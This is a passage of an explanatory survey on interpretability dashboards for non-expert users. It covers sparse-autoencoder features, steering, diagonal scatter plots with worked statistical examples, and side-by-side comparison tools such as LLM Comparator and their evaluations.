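# Interactive interpretability dashboards for non-expert users: design patterns and evaluations

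## What is an interpretability dashboard, and who are its non-expert users?

An interpretability dashboard is an interactive display of how an AI model behaves or what happens inside it, usually with several linked views on one screen. Such displays exist because developers train a machine-learning model on examples instead of writing its rules, and the result is a large set of numbers that even they cannot read the way they read ordinary code. A model can also score well on test examples for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Engineers, and increasingly people without training in machine learning, use dashboards to examine how models reach their answers.

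In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) describe a session with the dashboard of that name, which they built at Google. The user has loaded a set of film reviews and a model that labels each one positive or negative, and wants to know whether the model handles negation. The upper half of the browser window shows a cloud of dots (one per review), a table of the reviews and an editing box. Tabs in the lower half show predictions, charts and scores. The user searches the table for "not", which leaves 56 reviews. The model's score on those reviews is perfect.

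That could be luck, so the user opens a single review, which calls a gangster film "not the ultimate" of its kind. Color marks "not" and "ultimate" as the words that mattered most to the negative verdict. When the user deletes "not", the verdict flips to strongly positive. The user then restores "not" and replaces "ultimate" with "worst", and the verdict becomes mildly positive, as it should be. None of these steps requires programming. However, three wordings of one sentence are weak evidence. The perfect score is also a 2020 result for BERT, a language model much smaller than the ones people now examine with dashboards, and it does not carry over to them.

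### The parts of a dashboard

The word "dashboard" has no settled meaning, even for ordinary dashboards that track sales or energy use. *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Dashboards?* (Sarikaya, Correll and colleagues, 2018) collected 83 examples and found that people use the word for both a visual style (tiles of simple charts and large numbers) and a function (live monitoring of changing data). Most interpretability dashboards have some of the visual style but aren't used for live monitoring, since people open them to investigate a model and then leave. One exception is the interface in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). It shows a wheel of behavioral traits and a panel of how they change, next to an ongoing chat.

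The usual structure of a dashboard comes from a rule of thumb in Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." In the film-review session, the cloud of dots is the overview, the search for "not" is the filter, and the single review with its colored words is the detail. These views are linked, so a selection in one changes the others. If the user draws a boundary around a cluster of dots, the table of scores recalculates for that cluster. Without the link, the user would have to write down which reviews were in the cluster and work out the score by hand.

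Readers can find a dashboard's layout familiar and still be unable to read its charts. Sarikaya and colleagues graded their examples by the skill a reader needs, with bar and line charts at the bottom, scatter plots and heat maps (grids of colored cells) in the middle, and network diagrams at the top. Interpretability dashboards rely heavily on charts from the middle and top grades. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, ten of whom rated themselves "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heat maps.

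### Basic concepts

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes the text a user submits, called a prompt, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has its own way of splitting text. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft and colleagues note. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises them, partly using information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token, but a chat window shows only the resulting text.

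Researchers would like to identify concepts from a model's activations, but a single number in the activations tends to respond to many unrelated things. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem for a general audience. One hypothesis is that models need to represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them. A feature, here, is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as cats or Shakespeare.

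A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such patterns. One half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a fixed list of numbers, the "direction" of its feature, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both the gap between x̂ and x and the use of many features at once. The resulting features have no names, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. A dashboard label such as "cats" is therefore one model's guess about what a feature in another model represents. Hussein and colleagues put 16,384 labeled features of a Google model on a map that visitors can search or hover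 over. A large share of these features concern programming.

Researchers now disagree about whether the second network is needed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire report that neurons, the individual computing units inside a layer, are sparse and can be described concisely after all.

A probe is a simpler tool. Researchers collect activations from examples with known answers and train a small classifier to predict one chosen property from them, such as the apparent age of the person writing. Whereas a probe only reads activations, steering changes them while the model runs by adding a vector (a list of numbers of the same length), which alters the output. In the formula above, raising the strength of the cat feature by c adds c times the cat direction to the activations and shifts the output toward cats.

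*Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, shows how steering each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, changes its reply to "Who are you?" Each neuron was pushed in both directions, one at a time. About 4% of the replies (34,220 out of 884,736) identified the model as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up one neuron in layer 7 produced a reply identifying the model as a smallpox virus. Visitors see each layer as a square and each neuron as a dot, colored by the type of reply. They can show only one type, hover for a label and click for the full text, which again follows Shneiderman's sequence. A sister site, Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?*, also links its views, so clicking a layer's bar in a chart filters the list of replies. Another AI model generated the labels on the Qwen site, and no human has checked them.

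Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction. The colored words in the film review are an example. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) gives another, in which "France" gets the highest score in the prompt "The capital of France is". The term "feature" is confusing here because it means a piece of the input (a token, or a column if the model works on tables), not a pattern in activations. The scores are also easy to overinterpret. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which users mistook highlighted regions for causes although the model did not rely on them.

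### Behavior and internals

Some dashboards show only a model's behavior, meaning its inputs, its outputs, and how the outputs change when the inputs do. Others show internals, meaning activations or something computed from them. In an example from Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability platform, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answers correctly without writing out any intermediate step. A display of behavior shows only the correct answer, while a display of internals is supposed to show whether the model represented "spider" before answering.

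Lincroft and colleagues distinguish techniques that only read a model's internals, which show what the model represents, from techniques that alter an activation and measure the effect, which show what the model uses. For example, a probe can find a user's age in the activations even if the age has no influence on the reply. Readings can also be wrong. On the demonstration page of Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), visitors pick a token and get an English description of the model's state at that point, with a warning that the description may be incorrect.

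Anyone who can send prompts to a model can chart its behavior, but only those who run the model can access its activations. This is why the models on Neuronpedia have weights (the numbers set during training) that anyone can download. Users of a closed commercial chatbot can see its internals only if the company chooses to show them.

### Three kinds of non-expert

*Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) defines non-experts as people without training in machine learning who use a system's predictions in their own tasks. This definition fits a loan officer better than it fits someone chatting with a bot out of curiosity or a scholar who wants to study the model itself, and these people want different things from a dashboard.

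Members of the public mostly have to decide how much to trust a chatbot's reply, and some want to know what the chatbot infers about them. TalkTuner, a Harvard prototype that Weaver (2025) presents as "an interpretability dashboard" in *Inside the Black Box*, displays these inferences. One user said of them, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it."

Analysts and others who work with models have the narrower task of deciding whether to adopt a model and when to overrule it. The stakes can be high. For example, a drug-safety specialist considering a model that predicts whether water is safe to drink wanted to know exactly where it would fail before acting on its predictions.

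Specialists in other fields bring their own research questions. One of the philosophy students in the workshop wondered whether gender stereotypes show up in a model's middle layers, and prompted it with the pairs king and queen, actor and actress, followed by "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last one predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result is intriguing, but it came from a single prompt, and the student was unsure how to draw from it any firm conclusion about the model in general.

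### What analysts ask for: the "Are Metrics Enough?" interviews

Suh, Appleby and colleagues interviewed thirteen people at a large pharmaceutical company for *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), including the drug-safety specialist. Seven were data scientists. The other six were experts in areas such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance. They did not build models but had used regression models, which predict a quantity such as a price. All six rated themselves at least "somewhat familiar" with data science, and five had master's degrees.

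Data scientists and subject experts both worried about where a model fails, but data scientists talked more about metrics, which are summary scores of a model's accuracy or error. The median data scientist mentioned metric performance 11 times, compared with 3.5 times for the median subject expert. The experts also used "value" to mean a model's worth at work, while the data scientists used it to mean a number. One expert, who was used to judging results by p-values, found it hard to remember which scores were better when lower. Another said that many listeners would be too embarrassed to admit they were lost. One data scientist described keeping definitions in an appendix in case someone asked, but listeners too embarrassed to ask would be the least likely to see them.

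All six experts wanted to "play with the model" by entering their own inputs, and five preferred an interactive presentation to a static or short one. However, none of the experts knew what "interactive presentation" meant until the interviewer explained it, which weakens the support for dashboards. One data scientist had also seen demo audiences ask about colors and labels instead of how the data was collected.

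About six months later, four of the six experts returned to compare two slide presentations. In each, they were asked to choose between an old model and a new one. The first presentation, on cars' fuel economy, gave a table of metrics. The second, on house prices, added definitions, annotated charts and cases where the new model did worse. On a seven-point scale of helpfulness, those cases averaged 6.75, a heat map of errors scored 7, and a bar chart on which both models looked alike scored 2.75. These ratings are only a guide to what such users like, because there were just four participants, all of them saw the plain version first, and they gave opinions instead of answering test questions. The slides were also static. When the company tried interactive charts, the experts adopted them only after the builders had matched the charts to what the experts could already read.

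### From tables to language models

Around 2018, dashboards for a wider audience dealt mainly with models of tabular data, which make a prediction from one row of a table. A typical model used census columns such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) announced, with non-programmers in mind, a Google tool that let users change an entry in the row and see how the prediction changed. Columns like "age" are familiar to everybody, so users needed little explanation of the terms on the display. Two years later, the Language Interpretability Tool let users explore text models in a similar way, but it was mainly for people who build models.

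Language models don't come with ready-made column names, so designers had to find words or pictures for patterns that start out nameless. The number of tools has grown nonetheless. Neuronpedia now offers a search across 50 million features and other vectors, with pages for inspecting them and for steering. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia made its code open source in March 2025, added the English-language readings in May 2026, and presented a joint interface project with the MIT Media Lab in October 2026. Free access has not made these tools easy to use. Lincroft and colleagues observe that most tools for examining model internals are still designed for people with a researcher's background, and Eidt and Feldhus describe an "accessibility gap" that shuts out developers, subject experts and policymakers.

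Every design that tries to close this gap raises two questions. The first is which conclusions about the model a user can justifiably draw from the screen. The second is whether the design helps people without training understand the model or make better decisions, which has to be measured by something other than whether they liked it.

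## What does a scatter plot with a diagonal show?

A diagonal plot is a scatter plot of one quantity measured in two conditions, plus the line y = x. Each point is one item, such as a word, feature, prompt or slice of the data. Its horizontal position is its value in condition A, and its vertical position is its value in condition B. Items with the same value in both conditions lie on the line, items with a higher value in B lie above it, and items with a higher value in A lie below it.

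The closest spot on the line to a point (x, y) is the one where both coordinates equal the average, (x + y)/2. The point is (y − x)/2 away from that spot vertically and the same amount horizontally, so by Pythagoras its signed distance from the line is

d = (y − x)/√2

A point's perpendicular distance from the diagonal is proportional to the difference y − x, but smaller by a factor of about 1.4. To read the difference itself, a user has to look straight up or down from the point to the line. The blog post *Thinking about graphs* (2015) warns that the shorter perpendicular distance can give a false impression. The geometry requires both axes to have the same scale. The tutorial *How to create within-subject scatter plots in R with ggplot2* gives them identical limits and a square frame.

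The two conditions can be two collections of text, where each point is a word and each axis shows the word's frequency in one collection. They can also be two models' confidence on the same inputs, or the actual and predicted values for a single model. In the last case, points above the line are overestimates.

However, a tight band of points can hide sizable errors. Cox (2004), in *Speaking Stata*, compares field measurements of a certain altitude on 40 glaciers with estimates read from maps. The correlation is 0.993 and the scatter plot looks excellent. Cox then plots the difference between the two values against their average, which in effect rotates the plot 45 degrees and makes the line of equality horizontal. This plot shows that the median estimate is 135 meters too low and the worst is off by more than 600 meters. Cox grants that people readily understand plots with a diagonal, but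 argues, based on a statistician's judgment rather than an experiment, that a sloping line makes the differences hard to read.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers, and a sparse autoencoder marks which features appear in each answer. A feature for apologies appears in 20 answers from model A and 60 from model B. A feature for chess appears in 1 answer from A and 10 from B.

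| | Apologies | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in A | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Rate in B | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Distance from the line, linear axes | 2.83 | 0.64 |
| Ratio of B to A | 3 | 10 |
| Distance from the line, log₁₀ axes | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Rough 95% interval for the ratio | 1.8 to 4.9 | 1.3 to 78 |

Apologies lie more than four times as far from the line as chess on linear axes, where equal steps are equal amounts. If the axes are logarithmic, so that equal steps are equal multiples, chess lies twice as far from the line as apologies. Both plots are correct, but they suit different purposes. The linear plot is better for judging what readers of B's answers will notice, because it emphasizes the 40 extra apologies per thousand answers. The logarithmic plot makes it easier to find a habit that B has and A almost entirely lacks, which in this case is chess.

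The chess result is much less certain, though. The standard error of the difference between two rates is

√(0.001 × 0.999/1,000 + 0.01 × 0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.0033

or 0.33 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true difference could be anything from 0.25 to 1.55 points. For the ratio, the usual method works with its natural logarithm, whose standard error is √(1/1 + 1/10 − 2/1,000) ≈ 1.05. That gives an interval from 1.3 to 78, which contains the whole interval for apologies. The data therefore don't establish that chess changed by the larger multiple, although the logarithmic plot makes it look that way.

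Both formulas are rough when a count is as low as one, but there is a simpler check. If the models mentioned chess equally often, each of the 11 chess answers would be about as likely to come from A as from B. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 1, in either direction, would then be 24/2,048, or about 1.2%. So the models probably do differ, if chess was the only feature the user meant to check. The size of the difference is still very uncertain. One more chess answer from A would have cut the ratio from 10 to 5, and with none from A, the point could not have been plotted on a logarithmic axis.

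### Scattertext, step by step

*Scattertext* (Kessler, 2017) describes an open-source browser tool that puts words on such a plot and connects them to their source texts. The running example compares 123 speeches by Democrats with 66 by Republicans at the 2012 US party conventions.

The tool counts single words and two-word phrases. It keeps those that occur at least five times, but drops phrases unless their words appear together much more often than expected by chance. It then ranks the remaining terms by frequency within each party and divides each rank by the highest, so both axes run from 0 to 1. Kessler prefers ranks to logarithms because very common words such as "the" would otherwise take up too much of the axis.

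Using ranks makes the plot easier to look at but harder to interpret. A term's position depends on how many other terms it outranks, so its distance from the diagonal does not measure the difference or ratio between frequencies. Many terms share the same low counts, and one extra use can move a rare term past all the others with the same count. The tool breaks ties alphabetically, so a term's exact position within a tied group carries no information.

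Each term then gets a score for each party. Republican frequency runs along the horizontal axis and Democratic frequency up the vertical one, so a typically Republican term belongs in the lower right corner. Its score is its distance from that corner:

√((1 − x)² + y²)

A smaller value means a stronger association. A term at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.22, while one at (0.9, 0.9), which both parties use heavily, scores 0.91. The Democratic score works the same way from the upper left corner. The scores also set the colors, from red through yellow to blue.

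Labeling the points is harder, because finding the arrangement that fits the most labels without overlap is computationally infeasible for large plots. Scattertext starts with the strongest associations, tries several positions around each point, and leaves the point unlabeled if none is free. With alphabetical tie-breaking, it fitted 210 labels in the convention example, leaving about nine in ten of the 2,202 points unlabeled. Jitter, a common method that separates points by shifting them at random, left room for only 154 labels.

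Users can hover over any point to see its term and how often each party used it, and click to read excerpts from the speeches. They can't tell from frequency alone whether speakers used a word to praise something or to attack it, so they have to base any claim about what the parties said on those excerpts. Lists of each party's top terms appear beside the plot. Users can also search for a topic. For "jobs", the top related terms were "job creators" for Republicans and "workers" for Democrats. Kessler left "rigorous human evaluation" of these design choices to future work.

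### Comparing two models

*Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a tool built at Uber, plots inputs instead of words. In one case study, a data scientist had trained 12 models to tell whether Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley or H. P. Lovecraft wrote an excerpt. Each point is an excerpt, and its coordinates are the scores that two models gave to the same author. A score is positive if the model chose that author and negative if it chose someone else, so excerpts on which the two models disagree fall in the upper left and lower right quarters.

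In plots of one simple model against three others, the points formed triangles below the diagonal. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that the model outperformed the others on most excerpts. But the scientist had earlier limited the view to excerpts that both models in a plot classified correctly, so the triangles seem to show greater confidence, not fewer mistakes. In the same model's plot against a neural network, the points filled a rectangle. Each model was more confident on a comparable number of excerpts, which suggested that combining them might help.

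The scientist also drew a loop around excerpts that the neural network had confidently and wrongly assigned to Lovecraft. A linked table showed that "old" was the most frequent word in these excerpts and was also common in the Lovecraft excerpts. This could plausibly explain the errors, but testing it would require retraining the model without the word.

Comparing twelve models in pairs takes 66 plots, but Manifold keeps the number down by letting users fix one model and compare it with the rest. Arendt, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *CrossCheck*, call pairwise scatter plots "quite limited" because they cover only confidence and errors. They instead use a grid of small histograms whose rows and columns can be any recorded property, such as the model, the type of question or whether the answer was right. Clicking a bar opens the examples behind it, where users can add notes. When they compared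 models that rate how much a post resembles clickbait from 0 to 1, the grid showed that one team's models never gave a score in the middle of the range. A diagonal plot could show that too, but only for two models at a time. However, the histograms don't show which example in one bar corresponds to which in another. CrossCheck's designers revised it over five rounds of feedback, all from data scientists.

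A scatter plot with a diagonal can also compare two properties within one model. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) places each word by how similar its activations are to those of two word lists, such as male and female pronouns. The model was BERT, with small add-ons that adapt it to particular tasks. After an add-on meant to remove gender bias, even the names of countries moved closer to the female pronouns. This shift appeared only when the researchers fed in single words without a sentence. In full sentences, the add-on had removed the gender information. The plot showed the single-word measurements correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the add-on had given the model a new bias.

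### Sparse-autoencoder tools from 2025 and 2026

Recent tools that compare models or datasets by their sparse-autoencoder features mostly rank the differences and leave out the diagonal plot. The ranking can use the same numbers as the plot. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass each text through a "reader" model and record which of about 61,500 labeled features it activates. For each feature, they compute the share of texts containing it in each collection and subtract one share from the other, which gives y − x. Sorting by that difference would put apologies ahead of chess in the example above.

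The features belong to the reader model, so the method needs only text from the models being compared and also works on closed chatbots. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4, a 2025 model from xAI, with nine others on 1,000 chat prompts. They relabeled the top 200 features, had a language model summarize them into at most ten hypotheses, and had a judge model check every answer against each hypothesis. By the judge's count, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The judge's check guards against wrong feature labels, but the results still depend on AI judgment, since a language model also wrote the hypotheses.

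A difference in averages can miss a change that affects few items. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of each feature's strength between image collections, and uses the difference in averages only to decide which collection has more of the feature. Users get two ranked lists. In a typical test, both collections contained pictures of dogs, but one also had some dogs with surfboards and the other some with motorcycles. These images made up about 5% of the total. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method's descriptions of the difference averaged 0.55, against 0.30 for an older method based on captions.

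Other interfaces use different layouts. *ConceptViz* (2025) places features with similar descriptions close together, so distance on the screen doesn't represent a difference between two conditions. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features in a table by their relationship to a model's prediction, and acknowledges that some entries are spurious or difficult to interpret.

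### Crowding, rare items and chance

Rare features cause the worst crowding on a diagonal plot. Counts are whole numbers, so all features that appear in at most ten answers from each model share 11 × 11 = 121 positions. If there are thousands of them, most points are hidden beneath others. ConceptViz groups nearby points into hexagonal cells. Manifold and the BERT tool can draw contours around dense regions, and in one Manifold example the contours revealed a cluster that the ordinary scatter plot had obscured. Cells and contours show where points are dense but not which items they represent, so users still need a way to search for a specific item.

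The same rare items are also the most likely to fall far from the diagonal by chance. With two collections of equal size, a word that occurs five times in total has a one in sixteen chance of appearing in only one of them, even if both use it equally often. Scattertext's minimum of five occurrences would not exclude that word. A higher minimum removes more of these chance results, but it also removes rare but real behaviors, which may be what the user is looking for.

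Intervals avoid that trade-off because rare items can stay on the screen with their uncertainty shown. The tutorial on within-subject plots draws thin vertical and horizontal lines through each point to show its standard errors, which works for a few dozen points but not for thousands. Kessler describes an older kind of word plot that grayed out points whose difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Graying helps, but about 110 of 2,202 terms would still have kept their color if the parties' language had not differed at all. A user who has picked out the most extreme point therefore needs a correction for multiple comparisons before treating it as a finding.

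A ranked list beside the plot makes the largest differences easier to find and their names easier to read. The list needs a label stating what it is ranked by, because sorting by difference and sorting by ratio would order apologies and chess differently. A list of only the extremes also hides how many items barely changed, which is easy to see in the plot.

### Can the public read one?

Many people have little experience with scatter plots of any kind. In *Baseline Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population*, Rice, du Toit and colleagues (2026) asked 1,168 US adults in October 2024 whether they had seen each of 16 chart types. More than 85% had seen bar, pie and line charts. Scatter plots were in a middle group of chart types, each seen by 53% to 68% of respondents. Overall exposure to charts rose with education and fell with age. The survey didn't test whether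 people could read the charts.

Pew Research Center's *The art and science of the scatterplot* (2015) reports that, on a single survey question, 63% of US adults chose the right description of a plot of sugar consumption against tooth decay from four options. The share was 84% among people with a postgraduate degree and half among those with a high school education or less. The survey sampled 3,278 people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). Alberto Cairo, a professor of visual journalism, told Pew that the result was better than expected and recalled spending five minutes on the first scatter plot he ever saw.

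The Pew question was about a trend, in which people who eat more sugar tend to have more cavities. To read a diagonal plot, people have to judge whether two values are equal. Points close to the line do show a strong relationship, but they mainly show that almost nothing differs between A and B. Cox makes a related point about statisticians, whose experience with scatter plots comes largely from checking for straight-line relationships rather than equality. The 63% figure may therefore overstate how many people can read a diagonal plot, or understate it if the line and a short caption make the task easier.

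The difficulty of a question about a scatter plot evidently depends more on the details of the plot and the question than on the chart type. Verma and Fan (2025), in *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations*, gave 426 US adults questions from five standard tests of chart reading, after excluding people who failed a warm-up on basic quantitative skills. Participants correctly answered 71% of questions that required finding a value, 60% of those that required judging a pattern such as a trend or cluster, and 51% of those that required calculating with several values. But the chart type, the task and the source test together explained only 13% of the variation in difficulty between questions.

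The evidence against logarithmic axes is stronger. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, who see such graphs in their journals. On the study's overall measure, 93% read graphs with linear axes correctly, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. Non-specialists have trouble too. In an experiment with about 2,000 people, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* found better understanding with a linear scale. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that people misread the small marks on a logarithmic axis as if they were evenly spaced in value, although the scale did help them predict growth. Both experiments used curves over time, so their results apply to the axis and not to the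 diagonal. For a general audience, linear axes are the safer default, with ratios written out in words where they matter.

No controlled study appears to have tested diagonal plots in an interpretability tool, with experts or non-experts. The case studies for Manifold and the BERT tool involved specialists who already knew the models and the data. The closest experiments tested other charts of paired values and did not include a diagonal plot. McNeil's *On graphing paired data* (1992) found some evidence for a chart that draws each change as one of a set of parallel lines. *Which One Changes More?* (2024) had 50 online participants compare a circular design with a slope graph, which joins each item's two values with a tilted line.

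## What can readers learn from side-by-side text?

A diagonal plot can show that one model apologizes three times as often as another, but users have to read the answers to see what the apologies look like and whether they suit the questions. A side-by-side view usually shows two outputs for the same prompt. According to its documentation, Google's *LLM Comparator*, a free web tool, can be used to choose between two models, two prompts for one model, or two tunings of a model. Some designs instead pair a chatbot's answer with the one it gives after a change to its internal state.

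People can compare two short answers without help, but comparing long answers, or many answers, is harder. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who build or study language-model systems. All eight inspected outputs by eye, many of them in spreadsheets, and one start-up founder printed and read a thousand outputs.

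### Aids for comparing texts

The simplest aid is a table with one row per prompt and the two answers in adjacent cells, so that readers don't have to scroll between them. Highlighting then marks what the texts share or where they differ. LLM Comparator colors shared words green. LLMbench, which Berry (2026) presents as a tool for humanities scholars, can mark the differences word by word.

Both methods respond to wording, not meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share four words, while "It has no harmful effects" shares none with either. Gero and colleagues partly address this by matching whole sentences. Their software groups sentences that share many words and appear at a similar point in their answers, and gives each group its own color. In another layout, it prints each group as a list and grays out repeated words. This makes small variations easy to see but takes the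 sentences out of context, which a participant studying trademark disputes needed.

Other tools also show the probabilities that models assign to words. *LMdiff* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each token of a text. It also suggests texts worth analyzing, as Sevastjanova and colleagues note. The case studies in the paper show that the tool can suggest hypotheses, but not how often those hypotheses are right.

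LLMbench shows token probabilities for answers that the models wrote themselves, which makes the answers hard to align. Berry asked two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, about an essay by Italo Calvino. At the 26th token, Gemini's choice had a probability of 12% and GPT-4o's had 49%. But the answers were 399 and 287 tokens long, and the tool counted 281 positions where their tokens differed. Once two answers diverge, the 26th token of one no longer corresponds to the 26th token of the other, so most of these differences mean little on their own.

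### How LLM Comparator turns ratings into wins

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for engineers who have trained a new model (A) and want to know whether it beats an older one (B). A comparison typically covers hundreds or thousands of prompts, too many to read, so a third language model, the judge, rates each pair of answers and gives a reason. The software converts each rating into a score, from 1.5 for "A is much better" to −1.5 for "B is much better".

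The same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair, and the order of the answers affects the result. Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024), in a longer paper also titled *LLM Comparator*, deal with both problems by collecting six ratings per prompt and reversing the order for half of them. Suppose the judge returns these ratings:

| Answer shown first | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A is better | 1.0 |
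| A | A is better | 1.0 |
| A | A is slightly better | 0.5 |
| B | A is slightly better | 0.5 |
| B | B is slightly better | −0.5 |
| B | B is slightly better | −0.5 |

The six scores add up to 2.0, so the average is about 0.33. A wins a prompt if the average is above 0.3, B wins if it is below −0.3, and anything else is a tie. A therefore wins narrowly. If the third verdict had been a tie, the average would have been 0.25, which is too low for a win. The longer paper gives the threshold as 0.25 instead of 0.3. This makes no difference with six ratings, because the average moves in steps of 1/12 and cannot fall between 0.25 and 0.33.

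In this example, A averages 0.83 when it comes first and −0.17 when it comes second, so testing only with A first would have made it appear to win easily. Half of the gap between those averages, 0.5, is the benefit of coming first, which is larger than A's overall lead of 0.33. Averaging the two orders cancels the benefit if it is the same for both models.

An average can also hide disagreement. Three scores of 1.5 and three of −1.5 average zero, as six ties would, although the judge may have reversed a strong verdict each time the order changed. Users can click on a score to see the separate ratings. A model's win rate, the share of prompts it wins, omits still more detail because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

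### From scores to reasons and phrases

Each row of the table includes a short summary of the judge's reasons, written by another language model. The summary covers only the winning side. In the example, it would draw on the four ratings that favored A and omit the reasons for the two that favored B.

To find reasons that recur across prompts, the tool sorts them into clusters:

1. A language model reads a sample of the reasons and proposes three to five labels, such as "is more concise".
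2. The software turns every reason and label into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It averages the embeddings of three paraphrases of each reason to reduce the effect of wording.
3. It compares each reason u with each label v by their cosine similarity, (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A reason joins a cluster if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. It can join several clusters or none.
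4. The software removes labels that nearly duplicate others, asks for new labels for the leftover reasons, and repeats the process until there are ten.

The display then counts how often the judge gave each kind of reason in favor of A and of B. Kahng and colleagues checked the clusters against a slower model, which had agreed with human labels in 91% of 800 cases. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, their method scored 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 for two standard methods. However, the ten labels covered only about 43% of the reasons, so a user who reads just the cluster panel can miss more than half of them.

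Reasons such as "is more organized" are also vague, so the tool offers two ways to examine the wording. The first, which needs no programming, counts n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. For instance, "Here's an example" might occur 150 times in A's answers and 3 times in B's. The second lets users write a function that runs on every answer, such as one that counts words or detects bulleted lists. The tool shows the results in charts and next to the answers.

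### How six practitioners used the tool

Over 400 people at Google used the tool in three months, analyzing more than 1,000 comparisons. After five months, the totals had grown to over 1,000 users and 2,500 comparisons, although only about 280 users had analyzed three or more. These figures are evidence of demand within one company, but they don't measure whether users reached correct conclusions.

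Kahng and colleagues also observed six practitioners for about 45 minutes each, in sessions that included a tutorial and work on a recent comparison of the participant's own. None of the six was a non-expert, since all were software engineers, researchers or data scientists at Google who had run such comparisons within the past month.

Two of the users began by reading. One sorted the table to find the prompts on which their own model had scored worst, and noticed that it had answered a coding question with only code while the other model had added explanations. Filtering for coding prompts turned up more such cases, and the cluster "Provide clear explanations" favored the other model. This was still a hypothesis, which the user would have to save and test on new prompts. The other user hid the score column and tried to guess the judge's scores. This keeps the scores from influencing the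 user's reading, and a wrong guess identifies a pair worth rereading. However, the user still knows which column contains their own model.

Three participants looked for faults they already knew about. One searched for "I'm sorry", a common sign of a refusal, and another wanted to catch needless openings such as "here is". The sixth participant started from a category with an unusually high win rate, noticed a cluster about conciseness, and wrote a word-count function, which turned up irrelevant answers of one or two words.

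Most of these strategies rely on experience with models or on programming. Guessing the scores requires neither, so it may be the easiest to adapt for non-experts.

In a later survey of 26 repeat users, most of them software engineers, 18 said they often read individual answers. Of the 24 who answered a question about telling two models apart with confidence, 20 said the tool helped them do this. The survey measured users' confidence but not their accuracy, and it left out anyone who had tried the tool once and given up.

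### Chosen examples and mistaken judges

If model A loses to model B on 400 of 1,000 prompts, anyone who wants to make B look better has 400 pairs of responses to choose from. Sorting by score can also mislead readers unintentionally, because the top of the list contains only extreme cases. Reading a random sample of rows gives a fairer impression. LLM Comparator displays 95% confidence intervals for categories with few prompts.

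A random sample still reflects whoever chose the prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Model-diff* that standard test sets cover a limited number of inputs, chosen with particular uses in mind. Their method instead samples from a very large space of possible inputs and estimates how often two models' predictions differ by a given amount. This can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for, but the totals don't replace reading the text.

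Errors by the judge are harder to notice because they affect the scores, sorting and clusters at once. The practitioner who sorted by score read the answers partly for this reason. *CLEAR*, a more recent tool by Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, groups a judge's written feedback into recurring issues and counts them. This saves a lot of reading, but a judge that repeats a mistake will produce a large and convincing group.

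Readers with no training in machine learning can check a scoring model by editing an answer and seeing whether the score changes as it should. *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for doing this with models that grade students' summaries, which three learning engineers used for a month. Deleting a summary's first sentence cut some models' scores by up to 90%. These were specialized grading models that scored one text at a time, so the result is weak evidence of how often current judge models err.

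### What one pair of outputs hides

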